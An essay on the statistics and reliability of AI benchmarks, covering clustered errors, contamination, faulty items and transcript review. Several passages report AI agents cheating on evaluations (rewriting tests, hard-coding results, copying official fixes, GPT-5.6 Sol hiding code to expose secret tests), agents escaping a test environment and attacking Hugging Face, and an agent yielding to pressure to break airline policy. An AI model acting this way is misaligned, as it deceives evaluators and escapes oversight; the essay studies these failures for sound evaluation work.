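The formula for independent items gives intervals that are too narrow when items come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong, so those questions provide less information than the same number about separate passages. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

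SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*))

The sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions *i* and *j* about the same passage. Each *s* is the score on one question and *s̄* is the overall average. If a model tends to do well on some passages and badly on others, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Suppose a benchmark has 100 passages with ten questions each, and for each passage a model gets all ten right or all ten wrong. The benchmark provides only as much information as 100 questions, so the margin on a score of 83% is about 7 points instead of 2.

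In tests with Anthropic's models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one for DROP, 1.88 times for MGSM (250 math problems, each in ten languages), and only 1.10 times for RACE-H, another reading test. A report should therefore state the number of groups as well as the number of items. The 544 prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, come in families of four, so there are only 136 groups.

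Repeated runs of the same item also form a group. They help to average out a model's inconsistency, but don't add any new questions. If each item gets *K* runs, Miller's formula for the variance of the score is

(Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²] / *K*) / *n*

where *x* is the model's average score on an item and *σ*² is how much its result on that item varies between runs. More runs reduce only the second part. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 items and that the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One run per item gives a margin of about 10 points either way, and four runs give about 7. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave a margin of 5.7. Spending the same 400 answers on 400 different items would give a margin of 5 points, so new items are the better purchase if they are available and the claim is about similar items.

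Lowering the temperature to make answers more consistent isn't a good substitute. In one of Miller's examples, a true-or-false test, setting the temperature to zero removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between items. The margin with 100 items goes back to about 10 points, and the score now describes the model at a different temperature.

Two sets of tasks can have the same average score but different sources of variation. In NIST's tests, a set of AI models averaged roughly 83% on both Penguins in a Table (word problems about small tables) and Formal Fallacies (logic questions). Compared with Formal Fallacies, Penguins results varied less between runs of the same question and more between questions. Repeating the runs would therefore reduce uncertainty more for Formal Fallacies, while adding questions would reduce it more for Penguins.

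Mistakes in estimating uncertainty seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Correct intervals would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such calculations, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. The UK government's AI Security Institute points out that repeated runs are often grouped by item, items by topic and topics by wider domain, and has built a statistical framework that accounts for all these levels at once.

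### Results by group

An overall score depends on the mix of tasks. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam* came from errors in visual perception. With more image tasks, the average would probably have been lower and even less useful to someone who works only with text. METR's post on the limits of time horizons gives a more extreme example. Horizons for math were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a ten-hour horizon on software tasks might therefore have a horizon of only 6 to 15 minutes on visual computer tasks.

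A breakdown by group also shows where a benchmark has too few items to support a claim. METR's collection has 228 tasks, but The Decoder reports that only five are rated at 16 hours or longer. (This count is separate from the five long tasks with measured human times mentioned earlier.) If a model solves three of the five, its success rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 88%. One more success would raise the rate by 20 points. METR calls measurements in this range unstable and doesn't give precise time horizons above 16 hours.

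The many short tasks don't fix this. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical forum post, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes. Those tasks make up over a third of the collection, but success on them is almost no evidence of whether the model can do two days of work. The post proposes adding more long tasks, and METR's experience suggests that this helps. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR was working on adding more.

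Splitting results into many small groups creates a risk of false discoveries. If evaluators compare two equally good models in 20 separate groups at the 95% level, they have about a 64% chance of finding a "significant" difference in at least one group. A report should give the number of items and an interval for every group, and separate the groups the evaluators chose in advance from those they noticed in the results.

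### Intervals for samples that nobody drew at random

Most benchmarks aren't random samples, so all these intervals are open to objection. Miller assumes that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population. For Humanity's Last Exam, experts instead wrote questions of their choice within the rules, then kept the ones the models failed. Calculating an interval to a tenth of a point can make such a collection look more representative than it is.

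The objection is right that an interval doesn't cover every kind of error. In the invented example with 1,000 questions, the filter reduced a model's score from 60% to 12.5%. If the builders screened a pool 100 times as large in the same way, they would have 40,000 questions and a very narrow interval, but it would still be centered near 12.5%. Adding questions reduces random error, but not errors caused by the source, the filter, wrong answer keys or leaked questions.

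Leaving out the interval wouldn't solve these problems, though, and it would also hide the random error. A 4-point lead on 100 questions is weak evidence even if the questions are representative. If they aren't, the true uncertainty is usually larger, so the interval is best read as a minimum. In some cases there is no wider population to estimate. For example, someone who only wants to know how many of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős a model can settle needs to know about repeated runs and budgets, but not about sampling.

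Publishers can avoid most of the confusion by writing down what the interval refers to. For Claude Fable 5's 55.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, assuming 2,500 independent questions, the note could read:

The 95% interval is about 54% to 57%. It applies only to further questions that similar experts might write and that pass the same screening and review. The screening would have removed many expert questions because the models of 2024 could already answer them.

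## Refreshed tasks, leaked answers and corrected versions

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified after software engineers had removed faulty problems from an older benchmark. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many of the remaining problems had faulty tests and that leading models had seen some of the solutions in training. A high score on the same 500 problems had become weaker evidence of programming ability, so OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

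A score therefore needs a run date and a benchmark version. Items can leak, turn out to be wrong or be replaced, and builders can change the scoring rule, as ARC Prize did for ARC-AGI-3 in April. Readers can use the date to work out what might have leaked before the run, and the version to identify the items, answers and scoring rule used.

### Five routes for a leaked answer

Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types, ordered by which remedies fail to stop them. All five could affect a question that describes a patient's symptoms and asks which of several genes causes the disease:

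| Type | How the answer could reach the model | Remedy that fails | Remedy that can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data include the question and its answer | – | keeping the items private |
| Derivative | The training data include the published case report behind the question | keeping the items private | tracking sources; writing questions that no single source answers |
| Temporal | The question asks for a prediction from old evidence, but the training data include the later discovery | tracking sources, because they predate the discovery | asking only about outcomes still unknown when training ended |
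| Distributional | The question is new, but its pattern is so common in the training data that the model can skip the intended reasoning | writing items after training ended | altering the items and comparing scores |
| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test | every remedy above | isolating the model; removing answers from its environment; reviewing transcripts |

Keeping a benchmark private prevents only direct contamination, in which a model trains on the questions or on translated or reworded copies of them. Copies count as direct because they wouldn't exist if the builders had kept the questions private. In a study that Angulo and colleagues cite, a fairly small model matched GPT-4 after training on reworded test items. Privacy doesn't stop a model from training on the case report behind a question, which is on the web whether or not anyone publishes the benchmark.

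OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified contains examples that seem to fit both types. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized content over 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

In another case, the tests needed a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning included information about the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software project being tested. This looks more like derivative contamination, since Django's release notes would be public even if the benchmark were not. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks the models had memorized, so readers can't calculate how much the leaks raised the models' scores.

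Distributional contamination is hard to separate from real ability, because people also learn by practicing on similar problems. Models that do well on newly written math word problems often fail when someone changes the names or numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing such changes before scoring, then reporting results for both the original and altered problems. If a model solves 90% of the originals and 78% of the altered ones, the drop suggests that it relies on familiar patterns, though the changes may also have made the problems slightly harder.

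Leaks can also change which model ranks first, because two models that saw the same leaked items may not gain equally. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which contamination raised scores about 2.5 times as much for an 8-billion-parameter model as for a 1-billion-parameter one.

#### Answers found during the test

An agent asked to fix a bug may find the official fix in the project's version history. An agent with web access may find the benchmark's answers online, even if the benchmark came out after the model's training ended. Agents may also break out of the test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, when they escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Published accounts disagree about whether they were looking for the answers there. According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already worked out the correct answers from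 the benchmark's public code.

Looking up an answer is contamination if the publisher claims that the model can work out the answer itself. If the claim is that the model is good at finding published information, web search is part of the capability.

Acquired contamination also differs from what Angulo and colleagues call grader gaming. An agent that rewrites the tests so that any answer passes corrupts the grading without learning the answer. Isolation wouldn't prevent this, but a better-protected grader might, so a report should record the two problems separately.

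A benchmark's builders can't rule out acquired contamination for everyone who uses it. If the same model is run on the same test once with the network off and once with web search, only the second run is open to this kind of leak, so the evaluator has to report the conditions for each run. Angulo and colleagues write that the other four types can be assessed once, when a benchmark comes out. That seems too optimistic, because every new model has new training data, which may include test items that weren't in earlier models' data.

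### A record with room for "unknown"

The disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose has four fields and accompanies each published score. Evaluators report results by group, the elicitation budget, the controls for each type of contamination, and whether anyone else can generate new items. For each type of contamination, they enter "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". The paper includes a record for a clinical-genomics benchmark, shown here in plainer words:

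| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Results by group | four published groups, each with its size and interval |
| Elicitation budget | exact harness version, one attempt, temperature zero, retrieval off during scoring |
| Direct | controlled: no published answers for the scored items, and a marker string in the files |
| Derivative | not controlled: the items come from case reports that search engines index |
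| Temporal | unknown: developers report their own training cutoffs, and nobody can verify them |
| Distributional | not controlled: the benchmark compares scores with those on a harder variant |
| Acquired | controlled: network off and transcripts reviewed, but no boundary monitoring |
| Regeneration | items only, with no published generator |

The marker string, often called a canary, is a unique piece of text that developers can use to filter the files out of their training data. If a model can repeat it, the training data probably included the files.

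The record affects what a high score would mean. Since the model may have read the case reports, a high score could support a claim that it links symptoms to genes already described in the literature, but would be poor evidence that it can identify genes nobody has yet connected to a disease.

An "unknown" entry should come with one of three reasons: only the developer can verify the answer, the evaluators didn't check, or they know but are keeping it confidential. Evaluators can check for distributional and acquired contamination themselves, by altering items and reading transcripts, so "unknown" for those types usually means they didn't check. For the other types, they often need information that only the model's developer has.

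The entry for acquired contamination in the genomics record breaks the form's rule, as the paper acknowledges. Evaluators may enter "controlled" only if they have dealt with every route that applies: answers in the test environment, answers online, and a break-out from the environment. For a break-out, they need monitoring from outside the environment, because an agent that escapes could also alter its own transcript. The record lists no such monitoring, so the correct entry is "unknown". The software that checks completed forms would flag the mistake.

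The form depends on honest reporting, and outsiders can't verify most of it. It is still better than silence, because a "not controlled" entry at least lets readers adjust their conclusions. Omissions are common now, and none of the 38 documents in the paper's audit addressed all five types.

### Four ways to refresh a benchmark

#### Dated items

If every item has a publication date, evaluators can limit scoring to items published after the model's training ended. LiveMathematicianBench, for example, makes monthly multiple-choice questions from new mathematics papers and shows accuracy by month. Filtering by date greatly reduces the risk of direct contamination if the developer reports the correct cutoff and adds no newer material in later training.

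Monthly scores are hard to compare because the difficulty of the questions may change. Suppose a model scores 70% on questions published before its training cutoff and 55% on later ones. It may have seen the earlier questions, or the later ones may be harder. Testing an older model that finished training before either set came out can help show which. If the older model scores 50% on both sets, the later questions probably aren't harder, and contamination becomes the more likely explanation. If its score falls from 50% to 35%, difficulty could explain the newer model's whole drop.

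Even then, dates aren't a perfect check. Angulo and colleagues cite work in which just reformatting the items created or removed the apparent drop in scores after a model's training cutoff.

#### Rolling windows

Some benchmarks regularly add new items and retire old ones, or let evaluators choose items from a range of dates. LiveCodeBench lets evaluators choose programming contest problems by date. Its sixth release ends in April 2025, so if a model has a later training cutoff, any problem in that release could have been in its training data.

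LiveBench tests math, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following. Its builders aim to replace all the questions every six months and withhold the newest ones at first, according to *LiveBench* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluation code. Evaluators can select a release by date, such as June 24, 2024. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* explains that each release fixes the tasks and scoring, so scores are comparable within a release.

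An increase from 60% to 65% between LiveBench releases could mean that models improved or that the questions became easier. The scoring can also change. Inspect Evals warns that its code could break if an update adds a new kind of task with a different scoring method. A LiveBench score is therefore incomplete without the date of the release used. A report should also give the date of the newest question, because a benchmark described as "live" doesn't necessarily contain recent questions.

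#### Generated variants

A program can create new versions of an item by changing names, numbers or other details. A model can't rely on a memorized answer if the numbers are different, and if the program is published, anyone can use it to produce a fresh test. Angulo and colleagues consider this approach more durable than publishing a fixed set of items.

Two generated variants of the same problem can differ in difficulty, as multiplying 20 by 30 is easier than multiplying 37 by 48. To reduce the effect of these differences, evaluators can average over many variants and report how much the results differ between sets. They should also state the generator's version. A developer could train a model on millions of problems from a public generator, and the model might then learn the template without gaining the broader ability. Generated variants suit arithmetic much better than legal advice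 or software design, where a small change may require an expert to work out a new answer.

#### Blind tests

In a blind test, an outside organization keeps the items secret and runs the models itself. NIST (2026) launched a program of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July. Under its road map, experts contribute data that nobody else can access, and developers volunteer their models. NIST tests the models in a closed environment and plans to publish each model's score with the dataset, task, metric and uncertainty.

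NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all using text and images: controlling quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor structures (641 trials); reviewing genetic variants (10,000 trials); and recognizing public-safety emergencies in images (3,000 trials). The program launched with results from one example model, and NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

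A blind test makes direct contamination much less likely, and NIST gives every model the same data and metric. Training can still help a model on secret items, since they may rely on published sources or familiar patterns. A report should also state whether the organization that contributed the data makes any of the tested models.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the items. NIST plans to add harder tasks as models improve, so a score on a later version of any of the three datasets may not be comparable with a score on the current version, 1.0.

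### Linking one version to the next

The most direct way to compare two versions of a benchmark is to run the old model on the new version. That may be impossible if the company has withdrawn the model. Organizations that set exams for people have a similar problem, because last year's candidates won't sit this year's paper. They often solve it by including some of the same questions in both years' papers.

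Suppose model A took version 1 of a benchmark, model B took version 2, and 500 items appear in both. Model A got 60% of the shared items right. Model B got 72% of the shared items right but only 60% of the new ones. On the log-odds scale, 72% is 0.944 and 60% is 0.405, so the new items are about 0.539 harder than the shared ones. Subtracting 0.539 from A's log-odds on the shared items gives −0.134, so we can estimate that A would have gotten about 47% of the new items right.

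The calculation assumes that the new items are harder for both models by the same amount, which may be false if the new version tests different skills, for example by adding images. The shared items are also the oldest in version 2 and the most likely to have leaked. If B had been exposed to some of them, its 72% would be too high. The new items would look harder than they are, and the estimate for A would be too low.

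Builders should therefore keep the shared items private and check whether newer models do suspiciously well on them. They also need enough shared items, because with only 50, the 12-point difference between A and B could easily be due to chance.

### Faulty answers and tests

OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved them in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they found. The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). This share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors picked problems that o3 often failed. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of all 500, but there may be more faults among the 362 that weren't audited.

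In 49 of the 82 cases, the tests rejected correct solutions that didn't follow one particular implementation. For one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that names the function differently fails. In another 26 cases, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one set of tests covers three bugs, but the description mentions only one. The other seven cases had various faults.

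A model that failed all 82 faulty problems and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for improvement without solving faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including the one that required "edit_only".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, identifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, which identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed,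 so the true share could be higher.

Faulty tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. Some tests in SWE-bench Pro check so little that incomplete solutions pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 percentage points, so at least ten of the 80.3 points came from broken tasks. The model may have passed those tasks by submitting incomplete solutions, guessing the hidden requirements, or remembering some of the answers.

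FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult math problems, had a similar share of errors. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. Version 2 came out on June 12. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

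Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcement, reports that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar. If so, the old version was more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how many problems they could solve.

OpenAI had built SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro before auditing them, and Epoch AI had built FrontierMath. Their findings are more believable because they count against the organizations' own earlier work. But OpenAI also sells models that compete on these benchmarks, and none of the three accounts describes an outside check of the audit. Other researchers can examine the public SWE-bench tasks, but only 12 FrontierMath problems are public.

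### What to state about the items

A report should state five things about the benchmark's items: their dates, the version, who has had access, the rule for refreshing or retiring them, and any known defects. Epoch AI's page on FrontierMath's hardest tier supplies some of this information:

| What to state | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|
| Item dates | not given for individual problems |
| Version | version 2, released June 12, 2026, with 43 problems |
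| Access | two public problems; OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the full benchmark |
| Refresh and retirement rule | not stated |
| Known defects | 12 problems corrected and seven removed from version 1; no estimate of remaining errors |

The entry on access should cover evaluators as well as funders. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces. A benchmark that isn't on the public web can therefore still have reached several AI companies. The report should state which companies have received the items and whether they agreed not to keep them.

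A rule for retiring a benchmark could be based on a date, a score above which the benchmark no longer separates good models, or evidence that models can recite the answers. If nobody can generate new items, Angulo and colleagues suggest warning readers that the benchmark will degrade and giving a date after which scores are no longer comparable.

When builders correct a benchmark, they should keep the old scores published under the old version number. Evaluators can then rerun the models that are still available and publish the new scores alongside the old ones. If they overwrite the old scores, a reader who sees a model's score rise from 50% to 58% can't tell whether the model improved or someone fixed the answer key.

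## Transcripts of failed and successful runs

An evaluator who saves a model's answers, and not just its average score, can regrade them after someone corrects the answer key without repeating the runs.

Evaluators can keep three levels of record. The smallest is one average for the whole benchmark. Item-level results add the outcome for each item, and full transcripts add what happened during each run. The more an evaluator keeps, the more questions people can answer later:

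| Question | One average | Item-level results | Full transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well did the model do overall? | yes | yes | yes |
| Which items did it fail, and did other models solve them? | no | yes | yes |
| Which items look faulty? | no | often | usually |
| Why did the model fail an item? | no | rarely | usually |
| Did it solve an item in the intended way? | no | no | usually |
| Did it do anything harmful along the way? | no | no | usually |

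### What item-level results can show

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) asks publishers to release each item's content, the test conditions, the model's response and the score. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items.

With data like these, anyone can calculate how well an item separates strong models from weak ones. The usual measure is the correlation, across models, between the score on that item and the total score on all the other items. In a sample of 567 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, one item had a correlation of 0.84, so strong models usually got it right and weak ones usually didn't. For some other items, the correlation was near zero or negative. A negative value means stronger models tended to do worse, which can be a sign of a wrong answer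 key or ambiguous wording, but someone has to read the item to confirm that.

Item-level results can also show that a benchmark measures something unintended. In Task 15 of bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, a model might be told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asked what Emily is afraid of. Researchers grouped about 1,000 of these questions by how models' results on them rose and fell together. All the questions whose correct answer was "sheep" fell into one group, nearly all the "wolf" questions into another, and nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" questions into a third. Models therefore seem to differ partly in which animals they tend to name, and the average score mixes this tendency with the ability to deduce.

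When a benchmark asks for a single reply, the item, the response and the score make up most of the transcript. An agent may take hundreds of steps before its final answer, so recording only the item, answer and score leaves out most of the run.

### What a usable transcript contains

Kirgis and colleagues divide an agent's transcript into three parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Inputs | the task's instructions and rules, the system prompt, the available tools, and the conditions for stopping |
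| Execution | at each step, the model's reasoning and text, its tool calls, the results and errors, and the state of the environment |
| Outputs | the final answer, the reason the run stopped, and the grader's input, rubric and decision |

Evaluators can easily leave the stored answer and the grader's matching rule out of a transcript. In CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, one task asks for the color of a line in a plot. The stored answer is "blue", and the grader rejects "light blue". A reader who saw only the failed answer might think the model had misread the plot.

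An agent's inputs can be hard to reconstruct later because they come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider. Readers need all of them to judge whether the agent broke a rule. For example, searching the web for help is a violation only if the task prohibited it.

### Why a run failed

A failed run counts against the model's ability only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. Transcripts allow evaluators to separate at least six causes:

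| Cause | Typical sign in the transcript | What to do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Grading error | the answer is right but the grader rejects it | grade it again |
| Broken item | the instructions contradict the answer key or omit something essential | correct the item or drop it for every model |
| Missing tool | a package, file or website is unavailable | repair the environment and rerun |
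| Timeout | the run reaches a limit while the model is still making progress | report a failure at that budget |
| Refusal | the model declines the task or stops working on it | report refusals separately |
| Lack of capability | the model had a sound task, working tools and enough budget, but got it wrong | count it as a failure |

Checking the causes in this order makes sense because lack of capability is the explanation left when the others don't apply. The other causes can have large effects on scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured performance on METR's HCAST tasks by 16%, and overly strict number matching that lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by 17%.

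#### A model that refused

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), by Wynne and Ududec of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a case where refusals looked like failures. Nine models each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts. Each task required the agent to find a secret string, called a flag, for example by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program. Wynne and Ududec read some failed runs from ten tasks, used programs to analyze all the transcripts, and had a language model scan a small subset.

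Counting messages was enough to reveal the worst problem. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, labeled B4, were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed these refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. In the pass rate, these runs counted the same as any other failed attempt to find the flag.

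If a model solves 35 of 100 tasks and refuses 30, it scores 35% overall but 50% on the tasks it attempted. The 35% is the relevant figure for someone who wants to use the model for this work, because refusals don't help them. Neither figure reliably shows whether the model could be dangerous, because a user might find a way around the refusals. For B4, UK AISI could not say how many more tasks the model would have solved if it had not refused.

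Other models gave up more gradually. They wrote that a task was impossible, asked the user for help or listed steps for the user to take. These "soft refusals" are harder to classify because a model that can't solve a task may write the same things.

#### Problems that may not have caused the failure

Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to scan 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks on their Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent encountered at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, since even successful runs on two of the benchmarks almost always included a failed tool call.

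Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how often a problem occurs in failed and successful runs, then calculating a risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with the problem / success rate without it

If agents succeed in 30% of the runs with an obstacle and 60% of the runs without one, the ratio of the two success rates is 0.5. But the obstacle may not have caused the lower rate, because harder tasks take more steps and give more chances for something to break. Repairing the environment and running the tasks again is a better test. When the research organization Transluce installed missing software packages for a cybersecurity benchmark, performance rose by about 10%.

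Kapoor and colleagues also found that in over 60% of failed tasks on CORE-Bench and AssistantBench, a test of web research, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction. Ignoring instructions is normally a real weakness, but on AssistantBench the instructions conflicted. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, while the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models followed the scaffold and lost points.

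### Half the tasks in an airline benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues show how much checking failed runs can change a score. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks in which an agent serves a simulated customer and must follow the airline's written policy. The researchers first looked for tasks that almost no agent solved, or that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. They used these tasks to write a rubric, had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply it to failed runs, and then checked every task by hand.

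Half of the 50 tasks had faults. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the airline's policy. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. Removing these 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents (the chance that all five runs succeed) from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original score understated performance on sound tasks by nearly half. The two averages imply that agents scored about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

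The corrected figure may still be too high, because the rubric covered only failed runs. Reviewers could use it to find faults that lowered scores but not those that raised them, such as a task an agent can pass by doing nothing. People also disagree about what counts as a fault. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 of the 50 tasks, and 20 of those were among the 25.

The transcripts also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often, which would matter to an airline considering either agent for handling refunds.

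Failures with the same score can differ in how much harm they cause. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details.

### Shortcuts in successful runs

A shortcut that works is recorded as a success, so evaluators, who naturally look at failures first, may miss it. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench in which agents had located the benchmark's answers online. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, a scientific programming test, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. The researchers also found that a scaffold distributed with τ-bench contained real benchmark items as examples, so they had to discard runs they had already paid for.

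*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a SWE-bench Verified run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched a project's version history, found the official fix for the bug it was working on, and copied it, including the comments. On a CORE-Bench task, GPT-5.4 was supposed to run three programs and read the labels from the resulting plot, but it read them from the plotting code instead. Both models produced the right result, but neither run is good evidence of the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

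Shortcuts had an extreme effect on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Among other things, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested on the same type of scaffold. The model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

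| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 50 legitimate successes, 30 failures and 20 successes by cheating. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the evaluator excludes the cheating runs, and 70% if they count as successes. In METR's case, excluding the cheating runs also removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long horizon.

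METR does not consider any of the three results a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour result would be too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, and too high if METR missed some of the cheating. It is still the best of the three for a claim about doing the work as intended. A report should state its rule for scoring runs with cheating and give the score under the alternatives, as METR did. It should also include the prompts and task wording, which METR says can affect how often a model cheats.

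### Letting a model read the transcripts

People can't read thousands of transcripts of this length, so evaluators increasingly use language models. CAISI, a center for AI standards within NIST, reports in CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it built such tools to find and fix cheating in its own tests. The following procedure draws mainly on the advice of Kirgis and colleagues about labeling transcripts reliably:

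1. Decide what to look for and read some transcripts to learn what it looks like.
2. Write a rubric that turns a vague question, such as "did the agent cheat?", into specific conditions.
3. Have a language model apply the rubric and cite evidence for each case that it flags.
4. Check a sample by hand, preferably from transcripts that nobody used to write the rubric, and report the error rates.

A scanner, as evaluators call a model used in this way, can make two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that it flags, and specificity is the share of problem-free transcripts that it correctly leaves alone. Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four kinds of flaw and compared them with human reviewers, who graded each transcript from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a flaw that affects the result). A grade of 2 or more counted as a problem. With GPT-5.4 as the scanner, the results on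 the final test were:

| Flaw | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is accessible | 70% | 84% | 39% |
| The answer format is ambiguous | 25% | 97% | 37% |
| The answer is easy to guess | 93% | 86% | 62% |
| A tool fails | 74% | 89% | 16% |

The last column is low mainly because real flaws are rare. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 transcripts contain a tool failure that matters. The scanner would flag about 22 of them, but also 11% of the other 970, or about 107. Only 17% of its flags would be correct. A publisher that counted every flag as a problem would report a rate of 12.9% when the true rate was 3%.

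If the error rates are known, readers can correct for this:

true rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity. Here the formula gives (12.9 − 11) / (74 − 11), or 3%. The error rates have to come from the same benchmark, because scanners can misclassify transcripts from an unfamiliar one. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged the normal conversation between customer and agent in a newer version of τ-bench as leaked information. Sonnet 4.6 didn't, but it found only 17% of the tool failures.

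The comparison with people may also make the scanners look better than they are, because reviewers in the final test could see the scanners' output before giving their own grades. Mohl and colleagues also report that reviewers often had reasonable disagreements. Even so, the scanners led them to confirmed problems in widely used benchmarks, some of which would have been hard to find by reading random transcripts.

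#### How many transcripts to read

If a share *r* of transcripts has a flaw and a reader notices a share *s* of the flaws, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen transcripts is

(1 − *rs*)^*n*

Mohl and colleagues recommend checking about 75 transcripts if a person reads them and notices 80% of flaws, or about 120 if a scanner checks them and notices half. If the check finds no flaws, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of transcripts have one.

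Finding rare events requires reading far more transcripts. A person who notices 80% of cases would have to read about 3,700 transcripts to rule out a harmful action that occurs in one run in 1,000. Scanners are most useful for these events, and false alarms matter less because people can check the few cases flagged. One confirmed case is enough to show that a model sometimes deletes a customer's database.

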